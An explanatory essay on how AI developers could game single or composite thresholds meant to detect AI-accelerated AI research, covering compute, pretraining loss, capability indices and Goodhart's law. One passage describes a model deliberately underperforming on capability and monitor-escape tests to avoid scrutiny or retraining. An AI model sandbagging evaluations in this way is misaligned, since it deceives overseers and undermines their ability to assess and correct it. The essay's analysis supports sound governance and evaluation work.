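# Gaming single and composite thresholds for AI acceleration

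## What an acceleration threshold is and how a developer can respond to one

An acceleration threshold is a level of some measurement that a government or an AI developer agrees in advance to treat as a sign that AI is speeding up AI development enough to need a response. The response might be a duty to report, an outside inspection, or a halt until the developer has certain safeguards in place. Some proposed thresholds use a single number with one cut-off, while others combine several signals. A developer that wants to avoid the response has a reason to influence the measurements under both designs, and people who think about such rules disagree about which design makes that easier.

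### AI research automation and the case for a preset trigger

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do work that human AI researchers and engineers used to do. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides that work into generating and ranking research ideas, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. Automation ranges from a researcher asking a model for hypotheses to teams of AI systems carrying out every step. The worry is a feedback loop in which AI systems find software improvements that make AI more capable, and the more capable systems find further improvements. Chan and colleagues think at least some speed-up is plausible, though a shortage of computing power or difficulty fitting AI into real workplaces could reduce it. They leave open whether the speed-up would be good on balance, since automation could also help safety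 research.

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) describes a problem that governments in particular face, called adaptation lag, in which capabilities change faster than the measures meant to contain them. As of April 2025, the American and British AI institutes assessed models only before external release and had no way to track the systems that developers used internally for research, so rapid progress inside a company could catch a government off guard. According to the paper, most safety practices also take more than two years to prepare. Setting a trigger in advance lets people debate what counts as "too fast" while there is still time to do so.

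Their paper also shows how hard it is to turn the worry into a trigger. A workshop of 20 experts settled on two thresholds. AI agents reach the first when a lab would lose more productivity by giving up its agents than by laying off half its software engineers and researchers. They reach the second when they can improve rapidly (say, within a year) to catastrophic capabilities, using less than 100 times the training compute of frontier developers and help from at most a handful of people with generic technical skills. Clymer and colleagues call these communication tools, not triggers for action. Nobody can measure the result of a layoff that never happened, so a working trigger has to use a measurable stand-in for what people fear.

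### Single thresholds, composite triggers and combining rules

A single threshold depends on one measured quantity and one cut-off. The best-known example is the 10^26 operations of training compute used in some AI laws. A composite trigger depends on several signals. Chan and colleagues give the example of a lab that makes more use of AI in high-stakes decisions while the number of defects in its AI-generated research output also rises, which together would be a serious concern. They argue that no single metric tracks automation or its effects perfectly, but several can make up for each other's weaknesses.

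The combining rule turns several signals into one decision. With the two signals just mentioned, a regulator could act if either rises, or only if both do. With more signals, it could require a set number of them to rise, or take a weighted average, in which a low reading on one offsets a high reading on another. A developer can avoid triggering a rule that requires both signals to rise by holding down one of them, but has to hold down both if either is enough.

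Developers themselves are now proposing preset thresholds. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) for a shared measure of how well models predict text as a basis for common safety standards. Eight days later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how smart AI gets, with safeguards required before each step up, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

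### Three measures

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a developer uses to train a model. It is an input to training that a developer can estimate before training starts, which makes it convenient for a rule. But the same amount of compute produces a more capable model as training methods improve.

Pretraining loss is closer to a result. Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict an enormous body of text. Reinforcement learning (RL) then rewards good answers, which teaches the model to solve problems, write code and behave as an assistant. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. It does not depend on the RL stage, as Anthropic's chief science officer explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). If the model gives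 probability q to the token (word fragment) that actually comes next, the loss on that token is −log q, and the model's loss is the average over the whole text. Perplexity is the exponential of that average. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one quarter would have a loss of about 1.39, using natural logarithms, and a perplexity of 4.

A loss figure means little without knowing the text it was measured on. OpenAI published losses for 13 models on a fixed dataset from its own codebase, and Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to them in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The fitted lines show loss falling by about 0.022 a year up to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast. An acceleration threshold is meant to detect this kind of change, but lower loss does not guarantee better answers. *Perplexity Cannot Always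 Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) analyses cases in which perplexity favours the less accurate of two models, because it favours a model that grows more confident only if accuracy rises to match.

A capability index is a single score estimated from many benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models. The explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes how item response theory puts models and tests on one scale of difficulty, so a model can be scored on whichever subset of the tests it took. A cut-off on the index has the form of a single threshold, even though the score is based on many tests.

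Models with similar pretraining loss can score differently on the capability index. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. A limit on loss would have treated the two models the same.

### Goodhart's law

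The general reason to distrust any such measure once decisions depend on it comes from monetary policy. Around 1970 the economist Charles Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, estimated how much money people in Britain would hold at given incomes and interest rates. The relationship looked stable, and the Bank used it as one argument for dropping direct controls on bank lending. Within a couple of years the relationship had failed for broad money, the Bank's preferred measure, but not for a narrower one. In *Whither Now?*, Goodhart (1997) recalled that the same thing happened abroad, where the relationship that failed worst was almost always the one for the measure the central bank had chosen.

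At a conference in Sydney in 1975, Goodhart joked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for control purposes. In a later note, reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), he called it a throwaway line based on limited observation and no deep analysis. The British episode involved little that anyone would call cheating. Banks that were newly free to compete offered better interest on large deposits, and it may have become profitable for some borrowers to take out a loan and deposit the money again, which swelled the total.

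The psychologist Donald Campbell had independently reached a more pessimistic version in a paper presented in 1974 (Campbell (1976), in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*). Campbell held that the more people use a quantitative indicator to make social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the process it is meant to monitor. In AI, a badly chosen trigger could push research into forms that are harder to oversee, as well as making the figure unreliable. The best-known version comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'*, a 1997 paper on audit in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

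These sayings conflate several mechanisms, which Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*. In their model, a regulator cares about a goal G but can see only a proxy M, and permits whatever falls on the acceptable side of a cut-off c. For an acceleration threshold, G is the real speed-up and its dangers, M is the measurement, and the developer may carry on while M stays below c. The link between M and G can fail in four ways.

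- Regressional: M is G plus noise, so selecting on M also selects on the noise. Among models that score just under a cut-off on a noisy test of research skill, some are really above it.
- Extremal: the link held in the range where people observed it and fails outside that range. A relation between loss and capability fitted to models from 2022 to 2025 may not hold at the much lower losses of later ones.
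- Causal: the regulator's own intervention breaks the link. If a government orders labs to keep a minimum number of human researchers, headcount stops being a guide to how much of the research AI does.
- Adversarial: someone with other goals breaks the link. A developer could train a capable model never to produce the letter Z, which would make its perplexity infinite, to take a deliberately crude case from Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*.

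The regressional effect is the mildest and the only one that no design can remove. Suppose true capability and measurement noise both follow bell curves with the same spread, and the noise averages zero. If a model scores 10 points below average, the best estimate of its true capability is only 5 points below average.

Only the adversarial variant needs a second party with its own aims. Manheim and Garrabrant divide it into two kinds. In the first, the other party already wanted something different and exploits its knowledge of the regulator's measure, which they consider closest to Campbell's law. In the second, the regulator's incentive creates the behaviour, as in the possibly untrue story that colonial officials in India paid for dead cobras and people began farming them. An acceleration trigger mostly fits the second kind, because without one labs have little reason to want a worse loss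 figure. An adversary can also work through the other three mechanisms, for instance by pushing the system into a range where the old relation fails. A measure's failure is therefore weak evidence that anyone set out to break it.

### Five things that can follow

Suppose developers agree not to go below a certain pretraining loss until some safeguard exists. One response is restraint, which is what the rule is meant to produce. The developer postpones the training run until it has built the safeguard.

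The developer can also keep its loss where it is, report every number honestly, and put its effort into reinforcement learning, which the limit does not cover. This is substitution, which means moving effort from the measured activity to an unmeasured one that gives a similar result. Lorica notes that Anthropic objected to a limit on pretraining for this reason.

Manipulating the measurement changes the reading without changing the model's abilities, as in the example of the missing Z. Auditors would spot that immediately. Larsen and colleagues worry more about cases where it is unclear what counts as gaming. A company might change how it splits text into tokens, or train on an objective other than predicting the next token. Either change affects the measured loss, and a company could make either for ordinary engineering reasons.

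A developer can also try to change the threshold, or the unit it is measured in, without changing its models or its figures. Measuring per token, for example, leaves room for this. Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token and makes them look closer to any fixed threshold, according to Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. OpenAI employees quickly replied that they had made no specific proposal and that adjusting for the difference is not hard. They are probably right about the adjustment, but someone has to argue for it, and a lab with a fair complaint would make much the same case as a lab that wants a looser limit.

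Finally, the link between measure and risk can drift, meaning that it weakens without anyone trying to avoid a threshold. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* compared open-weight reasoning models (whose parameters anyone can download) with the same base perplexity over time. Their capability scores rose about 52% as fast as the open-weight frontier (95% interval, 35% to 75%). These developers had no cap to avoid; post-training and other methods got better. Ivanov is unsure whether the figure carries over to the leading labs' closed models. Under a cap, the same shift of effort would count partly as substitution, and the data might look identical.

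Gaming here means changing a measurement, or the activity it counts, to avoid a trigger without reducing the risk that the trigger stands for. Manipulation is gaming, and so is substitution when the motive is avoidance. Restraint and drift are not. Lobbying isn't either, because it changes the rule rather than the measurement, though it may leave a regulator just as uninformed about the risk.

### Why a model just under the line proves little

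A model can come in slightly below a cut-off for innocent reasons, although it looks suspicious. A developer that sincerely obeys a limit, and wants the best model the limit allows, will stop just below it. Some developers who never thought about the limit will also end up there because of their budgets and hardware.

A model can land just below a threshold by chance. If 13 models, the number in OpenAI's published series, were scattered evenly and independently over some range, the probability that at least one would land in the tenth of the range just below a given threshold would be 1 − 0.9^13, or about 75%. Real models are not scattered like that, so the calculation is only an illustration, but it shows why one near miss is weak evidence of gaming. Statisticians look instead for bunching, an excess of cases just on the favourable side of a threshold compared with what the rest of the distribution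 would predict. That needs many cases, and frontier AI has few. Even clear bunching would show only that developers respond to the threshold. To call the response gaming, an investigator would also need some evidence of motive, and evidence that the risk had not fallen with the measured figure, such as a capability far greater than that figure would predict.

### Two opposed incentives

By staying under a trigger, a developer avoids delay, inspection and the cost of any safeguards the trigger would bring, and it can keep using its own tools. Clymer and colleagues expect competition to push companies towards handing most of their software research to AI agents, so a limit on automation would restrict a company when it most wants to go faster. Developers also benefit from keeping their progress secret. Pachocki wrote that publishing OpenAI's perplexity figures "took some consideration" because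 they give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands.

However, AI companies also have strong reasons to look advanced, because customers pay for capable models and investors fund companies they expect to build them. Companies now publicize their automation too. Altman has said that OpenAI expects an automated AI researcher by 2028, and Alphabet has reported that AI generates half of the new code at Google (both cited by Chan and colleagues). A developer that told the market its researchers relied heavily on AI, then told a regulator they barely used it, would have to explain the contradiction.

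A developer's wish to impress counters its incentive to keep readings low mainly on measures that outsiders see and care about, such as benchmark scores. Hardly anyone chooses a chatbot by its pretraining loss or by the share of research decisions that the lab leaves to AI, so the incentive to keep readings low is stronger relative to the wish to impress on measures like these. The developer also usually holds the data for them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), an outside assessment of a risk report by Anthropic, found that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests of AI research ability and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration.

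Regulators also have an interest in what the measurement shows. Goodhart observed that authorities that set a target often want to show they have met it, and may tolerate manipulation so they can claim success.

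## The case that one crisp threshold is harder to game

People who favour a single threshold want a measurement that is simple, known in advance and hard to change. Most of the detailed work behind this view concerns training compute, because lawmakers adopted it first. An American executive order of October 2023 required developers to notify the government of any model whose training took more than 10^26 operations, until President Trump revoked the order. Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training passes 10^25 operations.

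### What makes training compute hard to fake

Anyone who knows the hardware can count compute. Based on figures in *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), one Nvidia A100 chip running for a week at its rated speed performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations, so reaching 10^26 would take roughly 10,000 of these chips a year. A developer can also estimate the total before training starts, from the model's design and the amount of training data. It has its own reason to estimate accurately, since Heim and Koessler put the computing cost of such a run at about $70 million.

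Outsiders can also check the figure. A cloud company can see how much computing a customer uses without learning anything about the model's design or data, whereas testing a model's abilities may require access to details that the developer wants to keep secret. The check is weaker when the developer owns the data centre, as Google does.

Heim and Koessler's most important claim about gaming is that, for a given design and training method, a developer that uses less compute gets a less capable model, and so probably a less dangerous one. A benchmark score gives weaker protection, because a developer might be able to lower a model's score on one test without making the model much less capable.

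This argument assumes a fixed training method, but a developer facing a limit has every reason to improve it. Heim and Koessler reply that better algorithms are natural progress, not circumvention. That is fair for improvements that would have come anyway, but a limit on compute also rewards extra work on efficiency. The effect is large either way. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from the Institute for Law and AI, cites research estimating that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling the compute budget every nine months. At that rate, a capability that needs 10^26 operations today would need about 6 × 10^24 in three years.

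### Why these authors want a first filter

Heim and Koessler do not think compute should decide which safeguards a developer must adopt. Compute predicts loss, loss predicts capability and capability predicts risk, but each link is imperfect and the errors add up. If each correlation were 0.9 and nothing else connected compute to risk, their correlation would be 0.9^3, or about 0.73. Nobody has measured the real figures. Risk also depends on things outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well society can cope with an attack.

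Their solution is to match the consequence to the quality of the measurement. A cheap, crude measure should trigger light duties, such as notifying the government and testing the model. More accurate and expensive measures, such as tests for dangerous capabilities, should then determine the costly safeguards. The Institute's article similarly calls for "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny" and a way to update the threshold. EU law already takes this approach to large websites, requiring a platform with 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the systemic risks it creates.

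The EU AI Act works in a similar way. A developer above 10^25 operations can try to show that its model poses no systemic risk. The European Commission can also designate a model below the line using other criteria, including its number of users, so a developer that stops at 9 × 10^24 can't be sure of avoiding designation. The best-known defence of a single threshold therefore supports using it as an entry point, with other measurements behind it. If crossing an acceleration threshold led straight to a halt in training, Heim and Koessler's own principle would justify using a better measure than compute.

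### The general argument

The case for compute suggests a broader argument for any single measurement that tracks the risk well enough. It has four steps.

1. One number leaves no choice about which evidence to stress. Suppose a regulator weighs five indicators by judgement, and each has a one-in-five chance of looking reassuring even though AI research is speeding up dangerously. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one looks reassuring is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%. The company can then build its case around that one. If everyone has agreed on a single number beforehand, it has nothing else to point to.
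2. A breach is plain. An official who wants to act does not first have to win an argument about how much each signal should count, and an official who would prefer to look away has less room to do so.
3. Auditors can concentrate on one quantity. They can learn how companies record it, compare those records with the cloud provider's, and spend their whole budget on checking it properly.
4. Lawmakers can write anti-avoidance rules for it. Under the EU AI Act, developers have to add up the compute they use for pretraining, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data, so moving work from one stage to another does not get them under the line. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed, would have treated a covered model as a new one if someone fine-tuned it with more than 3 × 10^25 operations.

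The first two steps support fixed rules over judgement more than they support one signal over several. A composite trigger with a published formula would also settle in advance what counts as evidence, and a breach would be just as clear. The savings in auditing and drafting, however, depend on having only one quantity.

Even a single quantity needs a definition. According to the Institute's article, there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute, and most estimates cover only the final pretraining run. Heim and Koessler recommend counting pretraining alone, partly because fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the total and developers fine-tune the same model many times. They also think the exact method matters little when the compute behind leading models grows fourfold a year. At that pace, a disagreement by a factor of two amounts to six months of growth. That is tolerable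 if the threshold is only a filter, but a company just under a hard limit would contest it.

Their reasons for leaving out later training are also weaker now. In 2024 they accepted that improvements after pretraining could be worth 5 to 20 times as much training compute, but expected these to help all models rather than let a smaller one jump several generations ahead. Reasoning models have since made reinforcement learning far more important. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* suggests that regulators could count the compute used for reinforcement learning, or even for running the model. It also cites versions of the California bill that covered models above a certain cost, or with capabilities similar to those of models over the compute line. Transformer admits that this is "a bit of a fudge". It also moves away from a single threshold, because a regulator now has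 to judge whether capabilities are similar.

### Sparing small companies

A separate argument for compute thresholds is that they spare small firms. Transformer published its article after California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked whether regulators should look at a model's actual risks regardless of its size. Learning those risks requires testing the model, so without a filter, every new model would need expensive tests for dangerous capabilities, including thousands of models that plainly don't have any. Many startups could not afford these tests, though OpenAI or Google could. A compute threshold limits the tests to companies that have already spent large sums on training.

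This is mainly an argument about cost, but it also applies to gaming, because a regulator that watches only a handful of companies can watch each of them more closely. Transformer argues that a company is very unlikely to train a frontier model in secret, because it would have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars and then lie to the government with a good chance of being caught. However, a company can also avoid a threshold without secrecy, by training a more efficient model that stays below it.

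Over time, the small-firm argument also conflicts with the safety argument. Heim and Koessler report that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every 2.1 years for machine-learning chips. A training run that cost $70 million would then cost under $18 million a little over four years later, so regulators would have to keep raising the threshold to leave smaller companies out. But better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. No fixed threshold can serve both purposes for long, and each revision gives companies an opportunity to lobby.

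### Pachocki's proposal

Pachocki bases his proposal on log-perplexity, another name for pretraining loss, which is a measure closer to what models can do. In his view, most of a modern model's intelligence comes from training a very good predictor, and prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning bring it out. He therefore regards progress in pretraining as the best guide to where AI is going.

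Pachocki also thinks important abilities arrive as the loss falls, according to Kanchwala's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. GPT-4, with a loss of about 0.91, was the first OpenAI model that could make productive use of step-by-step reasoning. After OpenAI upgraded to a model with a loss of about 0.76, the company's attempts at open mathematics problems began to produce groundbreaking results. Pachocki expects more abilities to appear between about 0.68 and 0.70, but says OpenAI does not know what they will be and may not be testing for them.

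The differences in loss look tiny. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a loss of 0.76 means the model gives the correct next token a geometric-average probability of about 47%, compared with about 50% at 0.69. Pachocki admits that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which level. This weakens the case for any particular cut-off, but it is also a reason to stop and look before entering a range that no model has reached.

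Pachocki proposes that developers agree on a first limit and not cross it until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. One example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which overseers read the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Further limits would follow, each with its own conditions. He doubts that safety research will keep up on its own, even with AI doing some of the work, because automated research could bring a rush of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027.

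Pachocki prefers perplexity to benchmarks because tests of specific abilities soon lose their usefulness as models improve, while perplexity has remained "informative" (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *OpenAI chief scientist proposes perplexity as a way to limit AI development*). Once the best models answer nearly every question correctly, a test can no longer show how fast they are improving. In practice, models have not yet reached a similar maximum in prediction. Kaplan sees drawbacks in basing a limit on loss, but agrees that loss can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

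Perplexity can also reflect acceleration that compute misses. If AI systems discover a more efficient way to train models, a company can build a better predictor with the same number of operations, so perplexity falls while compute stays the same. A METR staff member, speaking personally, made a similar point in a comment quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), saying that efficiency gains seem to be a very large part of the acceleration in AI research, so perplexity is a much better basis for pacing than compute alone. The same post quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who called perplexity "a natural metric to track and create limits around" in many possible schemes for pacing AI. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog, also welcomed the measure but objected that it covers only pretraining and is hard to compare between companies.

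Pachocki called for limits based on "perplexity and other measurements" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*), not for a single threshold. Perplexity would be the most prominent part of his scheme, but he did not name the other measurements or say how developers should combine them with it. He also gave no level or starting date for the first limit, so the scheme does not yet have a crisp threshold that anyone could test. Abu-Fadel notes that the proposal also leaves open who would check compliance.

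### Stopping just short

The main objection to a crisp threshold is that developers know exactly where to stop. A company can plan a training run to finish slightly under the limit and avoid the consequences of crossing it. It would be less sure how far it could go if officials used several signals and had some discretion.

Supporters can reply that the rule may be meant to make companies stop short of the limit. If companies agree not to go below a loss of 0.70 and one of them halts at 0.71, it has stayed out of the range where Pachocki expects unfamiliar abilities, as it promised, and its motive hardly matters. A company that knows exactly where the limit is can also plan around it, and its rivals can see that it has kept its word.

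The reply works much better for a limit than for a filter. A model trained with 9.9 × 10^25 operations is barely less capable than one trained with 10^26, yet under a filter at 10^26 its developer escapes the inspection that the filter is meant to trigger. Regulators can reduce the damage by setting the threshold well below the level that worries them. Heim and Koessler suggest a margin of about a factor of ten to allow for later improvements in post-training, and the same margin would help here. To stay under the lower threshold, a developer would have to give up nine-tenths of its compute, though the regulator would also have to inspect more harmless models.

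Even for a limit, the reply assumes that a model held at the line stays roughly as capable as it was when people chose the line. Ivanov's estimate for open-weight models suggests that models held there would keep getting more capable. If the estimate carries over to the leading companies, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of AI progress, which would still give safety researchers about twice as long before models reached any given level of capability. But to hold capability constant, developers would have to keep tightening the limit, giving up pretraining they had allowed themselves the year before.

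## The case that a basket of signals is harder to game

People who favour a composite trigger think a developer can usually find an easy way to hold down one number but will struggle to hold down several that measure different things. The argument appeared early in the debate over training compute. In July 2024 Sara Hooker, then head of the research arm of the AI company Cohere, published *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. Hooker wrote that "the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and rapidly changing" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026), called hard-coded thresholds shortsighted, and proposed judging models on an index of several measures.

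Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) turned the essay into advice for policymakers and gave two examples of how developers could game a compute threshold. The American executive order set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained on biological sequence data, a thousand times lower than the general one, so a developer could limit its biological data to stay out of the stricter category. A developer could also hold down its compute and improve the model by other means, such as cleaner data. The paper notes that Cohere's 8-billion-parameter Aya 23 outperforms the older, 176-billion-parameter BLOOM. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because compute depends on the amount of training text as well as the number of parameters. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 22 times as much text as BLOOM would use about as much compute. The paper names no developer that did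 either thing to avoid a rule.

Cohere suggests adding other criteria to compute, such as where people use a model and how many people it affects. It also suggests a moving threshold, which would single out models in the top percentiles on a regularly updated set of benchmarks. A developer would find it hard to stay just below this threshold because it depends on how well rivals score. But a percentile rule detects acceleration poorly, because some model is always in the top tenth however fast the field improves, and the ranking stays the same if every model improves at once.

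Cohere trains and sells language models, so it has a commercial interest in how governments regulate them. A company might well prefer a broad assessment that it can dispute to a number that it can't. But compute thresholds could also have suited Cohere, because few models had reached them in 2024 and a rule covering small but capable models could have applied to Cohere sooner. Heim and Koessler, who want compute used only as a first filter, also call for research on combining it with capability tests and user numbers.

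### What it costs to look worse

Anthropic's Kaplan gave the argument a firmer economic basis in December 2026, when he replied to Pachocki's proposal for limits based on pretraining loss. The fullest account of this part of his reply is in a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

Kaplan starts with ordinary engineering choices in pretraining, some of which can make the loss look worse without hurting the model produced by later reinforcement learning. Under a cap, a lab would have less reason to choose the option with the better loss, even if it didn't intend to cheat.

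He then argues that distorting some measures would hurt a developer much more than distorting others. A worse pretraining loss figure would do it almost no harm, because customers do not buy pretraining loss and the lab's own staff have no direct use for it. A capability index measures the finished model, so to make that score look worse, the developer has to make its product worse, which hurts it commercially, or misreport the result, which auditors can catch more easily.

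A company that wanted a low score could get one without making its product worse or misreporting the result, by testing its model under weaker settings than its staff use every day. A model's score depends on how testers run it, including which tools it has and how long it can work. Anthropic's own comparison used the best internal settings for Claude and public settings for OpenAI's models, as 机器之心 notes. An auditor would have to know how a company's staff use its model to notice that the test settings were weaker.

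The commercial penalty is also weaker for models that nobody outside the company can buy. Anthropic's strongest internal model in November scored 186.3 on the company's version of the capability index, compared with 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2, its best released model. If the company weakened the internal model, customers would not notice, but its researchers would, because they would have a worse assistant. This may seriously slow the future progress of a lab that hopes to automate its research, but it would not reduce the lab's sales.

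A developer that writes most of the tests in an index has more ways to influence its score than one evaluated on other people's tests. Anthropic's index covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to the reference entry *Epoch AI*.

### Kaplan's four measures

The argument about difficulty of gaming, by itself, supports replacing an easily gamed measure with one that is harder to game. A cap on the capability index alone would do that. Using several measures helps because each misses something another can detect.

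Kaplan would keep pretraining loss as an early warning because a lab can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, quotes him as saying that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". A very low loss is therefore worrying in itself, but a high loss is little reassurance because reinforcement learning can still add a lot of capability. Kaplan's data on this point come from both companies' models. The capability index is measured after all training is finished and is meant to detect capabilities that loss misses.

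He would also test whether models can escape the systems that monitor them. This ability is weak evidence about the speed of AI research, but it affects how dangerous a speed-up would be, because a lab that hands research to AI agents has to be able to see what they are doing. Chan and colleagues note that AI systems may introduce errors into research more often, which would increase the need for oversight just as the number of people involved falls.

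The last measure is how much AI speeds up AI research and how far humans remain involved. It is the only one of the four that is meant to measure acceleration directly. The others describe a model at one moment, so a regulator would need a series of readings to work out how fast things were changing. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that existing pretrained models are already good enough for further training to turn them into superhuman AI researchers. A good measure of research automation should detect that change, which a loss limit would miss even if it held.

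Kaplan works for a company that would be subject to any limit, and he was answering a rival's proposal. Some support comes from people outside the large labs. Lorica thinks AI's share of model development and people's ability to monitor the systems deserve at least as much attention as the usual performance measures. Larsen and colleagues see a loss limit as one possible part of a wider scheme, though they would welcome it even on its own.

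The news accounts of Kaplan's scheme list measures to track but give no cut-off for any of them and no rule for combining them. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that he would pair the measures with a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that labs wait for a set period before using a new internal model to develop stronger AI. The wait would give evaluators time to take the measurements, but someone would still have to decide which results should extend it.

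### Three assumptions

The case for a basket assumes that no single easy act can move all the signals, but several tests can share a weakness. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the think tank IAPS, describes how a model might underperform on a dangerous-capability test if it recognizes that a high score could lead to scrutiny or retraining. Such a model could lower both its capability score and its score for escaping monitoring, perhaps without its developer knowing. Pretraining loss and records of how researchers spend their time would be much less exposed to this problem. A basket of ten behavioural tests may therefore give less protection than two signals from different sources.

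How much a basket helps depends on whether its indicators' errors are independent. Suppose five indicators each have a one-in-five chance of looking reassuring during a dangerous speed-up. If officials must act whenever any one of them looks alarming, the developer avoids intervention only when all five look reassuring. With independent errors, the chance of that is 0.2^5, or about 1 in 3,000. If a single cause makes all five look reassuring together, the chance is 1 in 5, the same as with one indicator.

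The argument also assumes that at least some of the signals are hard to manipulate. Manipulating four measures of things nobody buys or uses would take more effort than manipulating one, but perhaps not much more. If any signal alone can set off the trigger, one that is hard to manipulate is enough to protect the whole basket, provided it tracks the risk, because the developer gains nothing by suppressing the others if it can't suppress that one.

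The combining rule must also not let one low signal prevent the trigger when the others are high. Suppose two signals are scored from 0 to 100, and the trigger is an average of 70. A model that scores 90 on capability and 60 on a loss-based scale averages 75 and meets it. If the developer makes the loss look worse, so that the second score drops to 45, the average falls to 67.5 and the model no longer meets the trigger, although it is just as capable. If the rule required every signal to be high, adding pretraining loss to a capability threshold would weaken the threshold, because the developer would need to suppress only the easier one.

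Averaging can also hide a problem inside a single signal. In a plain average of 200 tests, a 40-point drop on each of the five that concern AI research lowers the overall score by one point. The capability index uses a more elaborate method, but a score for general ability can still be a poor measure of one skill. A developer could conceal the ability that matters most for acceleration with almost no change to its headline score or its appeal to customers. This is a good reason to report research ability separately.

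### More signals, more excuses

Critics answer that a basket lets a developer choose which signals to suppress, and lets officials reluctant to act against a leading company say the evidence is mixed.

OpenAI's recent results show how easily this could happen. According to 机器之心, METR, where Cotra and Denain work, saw no acceleration in the capability index comparable to the one they found in OpenAI's pretraining loss. An official could truthfully cite the loss to justify intervening or the index to justify waiting. An official who preferred to wait could also point out that OpenAI measured the loss on its own codebase, so it might mostly reflect progress in programming.

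Larsen and colleagues consider a loss limit less gameable than a requirement to write a convincing argument that a model is safe, because a loss limit involves a concrete metric. A basket of signals that officials weigh by judgement loses some of that advantage. A published rule for combining the signals would restore much of it, and Kaplan's cost argument applies equally well to a basket with such a rule. This weakness is greatest in a list of things to "take into account", which is also the easiest kind of composite trigger for companies and governments to agree on.

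### When disagreement between signals exposes manipulation

Supporters of a basket can reply that inconsistent signals are evidence of gaming. Suppose a lab lets its loss look worse to stay within a cap, but its finished model performs as well as one built on a much better predictor. An auditor who has both figures for the lab's earlier models can see that the new one doesn't fit the pattern. To hide the gap, the lab would also have to lower the capability score and accept the consequences Kaplan describes, so including that score makes the loss harder to game.

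This works only if the relation between the signals is steady among honest models, and at the moment it isn't. Better reinforcement learning makes a model more capable than its loss would suggest, and a falsely poor loss figure would create the same pattern. From the two numbers alone, an auditor could not tell whether a lab was good at reinforcement learning or was hiding good pretraining. They would need training records or direct access to the pretrained model. OpenAI's models show the opposite pattern, since their loss has improved faster than the capability index. That gap arose before any cap existed, so the company could not have been distorting either figure to avoid one.

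The auditor also needs comparable figures. Faisal explains that Anthropic and OpenAI measure loss on different data and in different units, so outsiders can compare the shapes of their curves but not the levels. For now, an auditor would have to compare a lab with its own past figures. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily make a shared dataset for all the leading companies. Even with a shared dataset, the check would fail if the lab could adjust every signal together, because the false readings would agree.

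Finally, someone must be required to follow up on a mismatch. If both sides just use it as another argument, the critics' case gets stronger. A rule could instead say that an unexplained mismatch opens an inspection, in which the developer must explain it. That would produce many false alarms. Four signals make six pairs, and if an auditor flags any gap that an honest model would show one time in twenty, an honest model has a 1 − 0.95^6, or about 26%, chance of at least one flag, treating the pairs as independent. A regulator that watches a few companies could ask questions that often, but it could hardly halt a training run each time.

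## The case that who measures matters more than how many signals there are

The arguments for a single threshold and for a basket both rest largely on the assumption that the figures are honest. A third view is that this assumption is unsafe when a developer measures itself, because the developer can skew several numbers as well as one. If outsiders measure instead, either kind of trigger can work, provided someone also has the power to act against a developer that obeys the letter of the rule but defeats its purpose.

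That second condition matters because a lab can report an accurate figure and still substitute other inputs for the one being measured. An auditor could correctly confirm that a lab stayed under a compute limit without learning that cleaner data had made its model as capable as models above the limit. Someone therefore has to be able to check more than the compute total.

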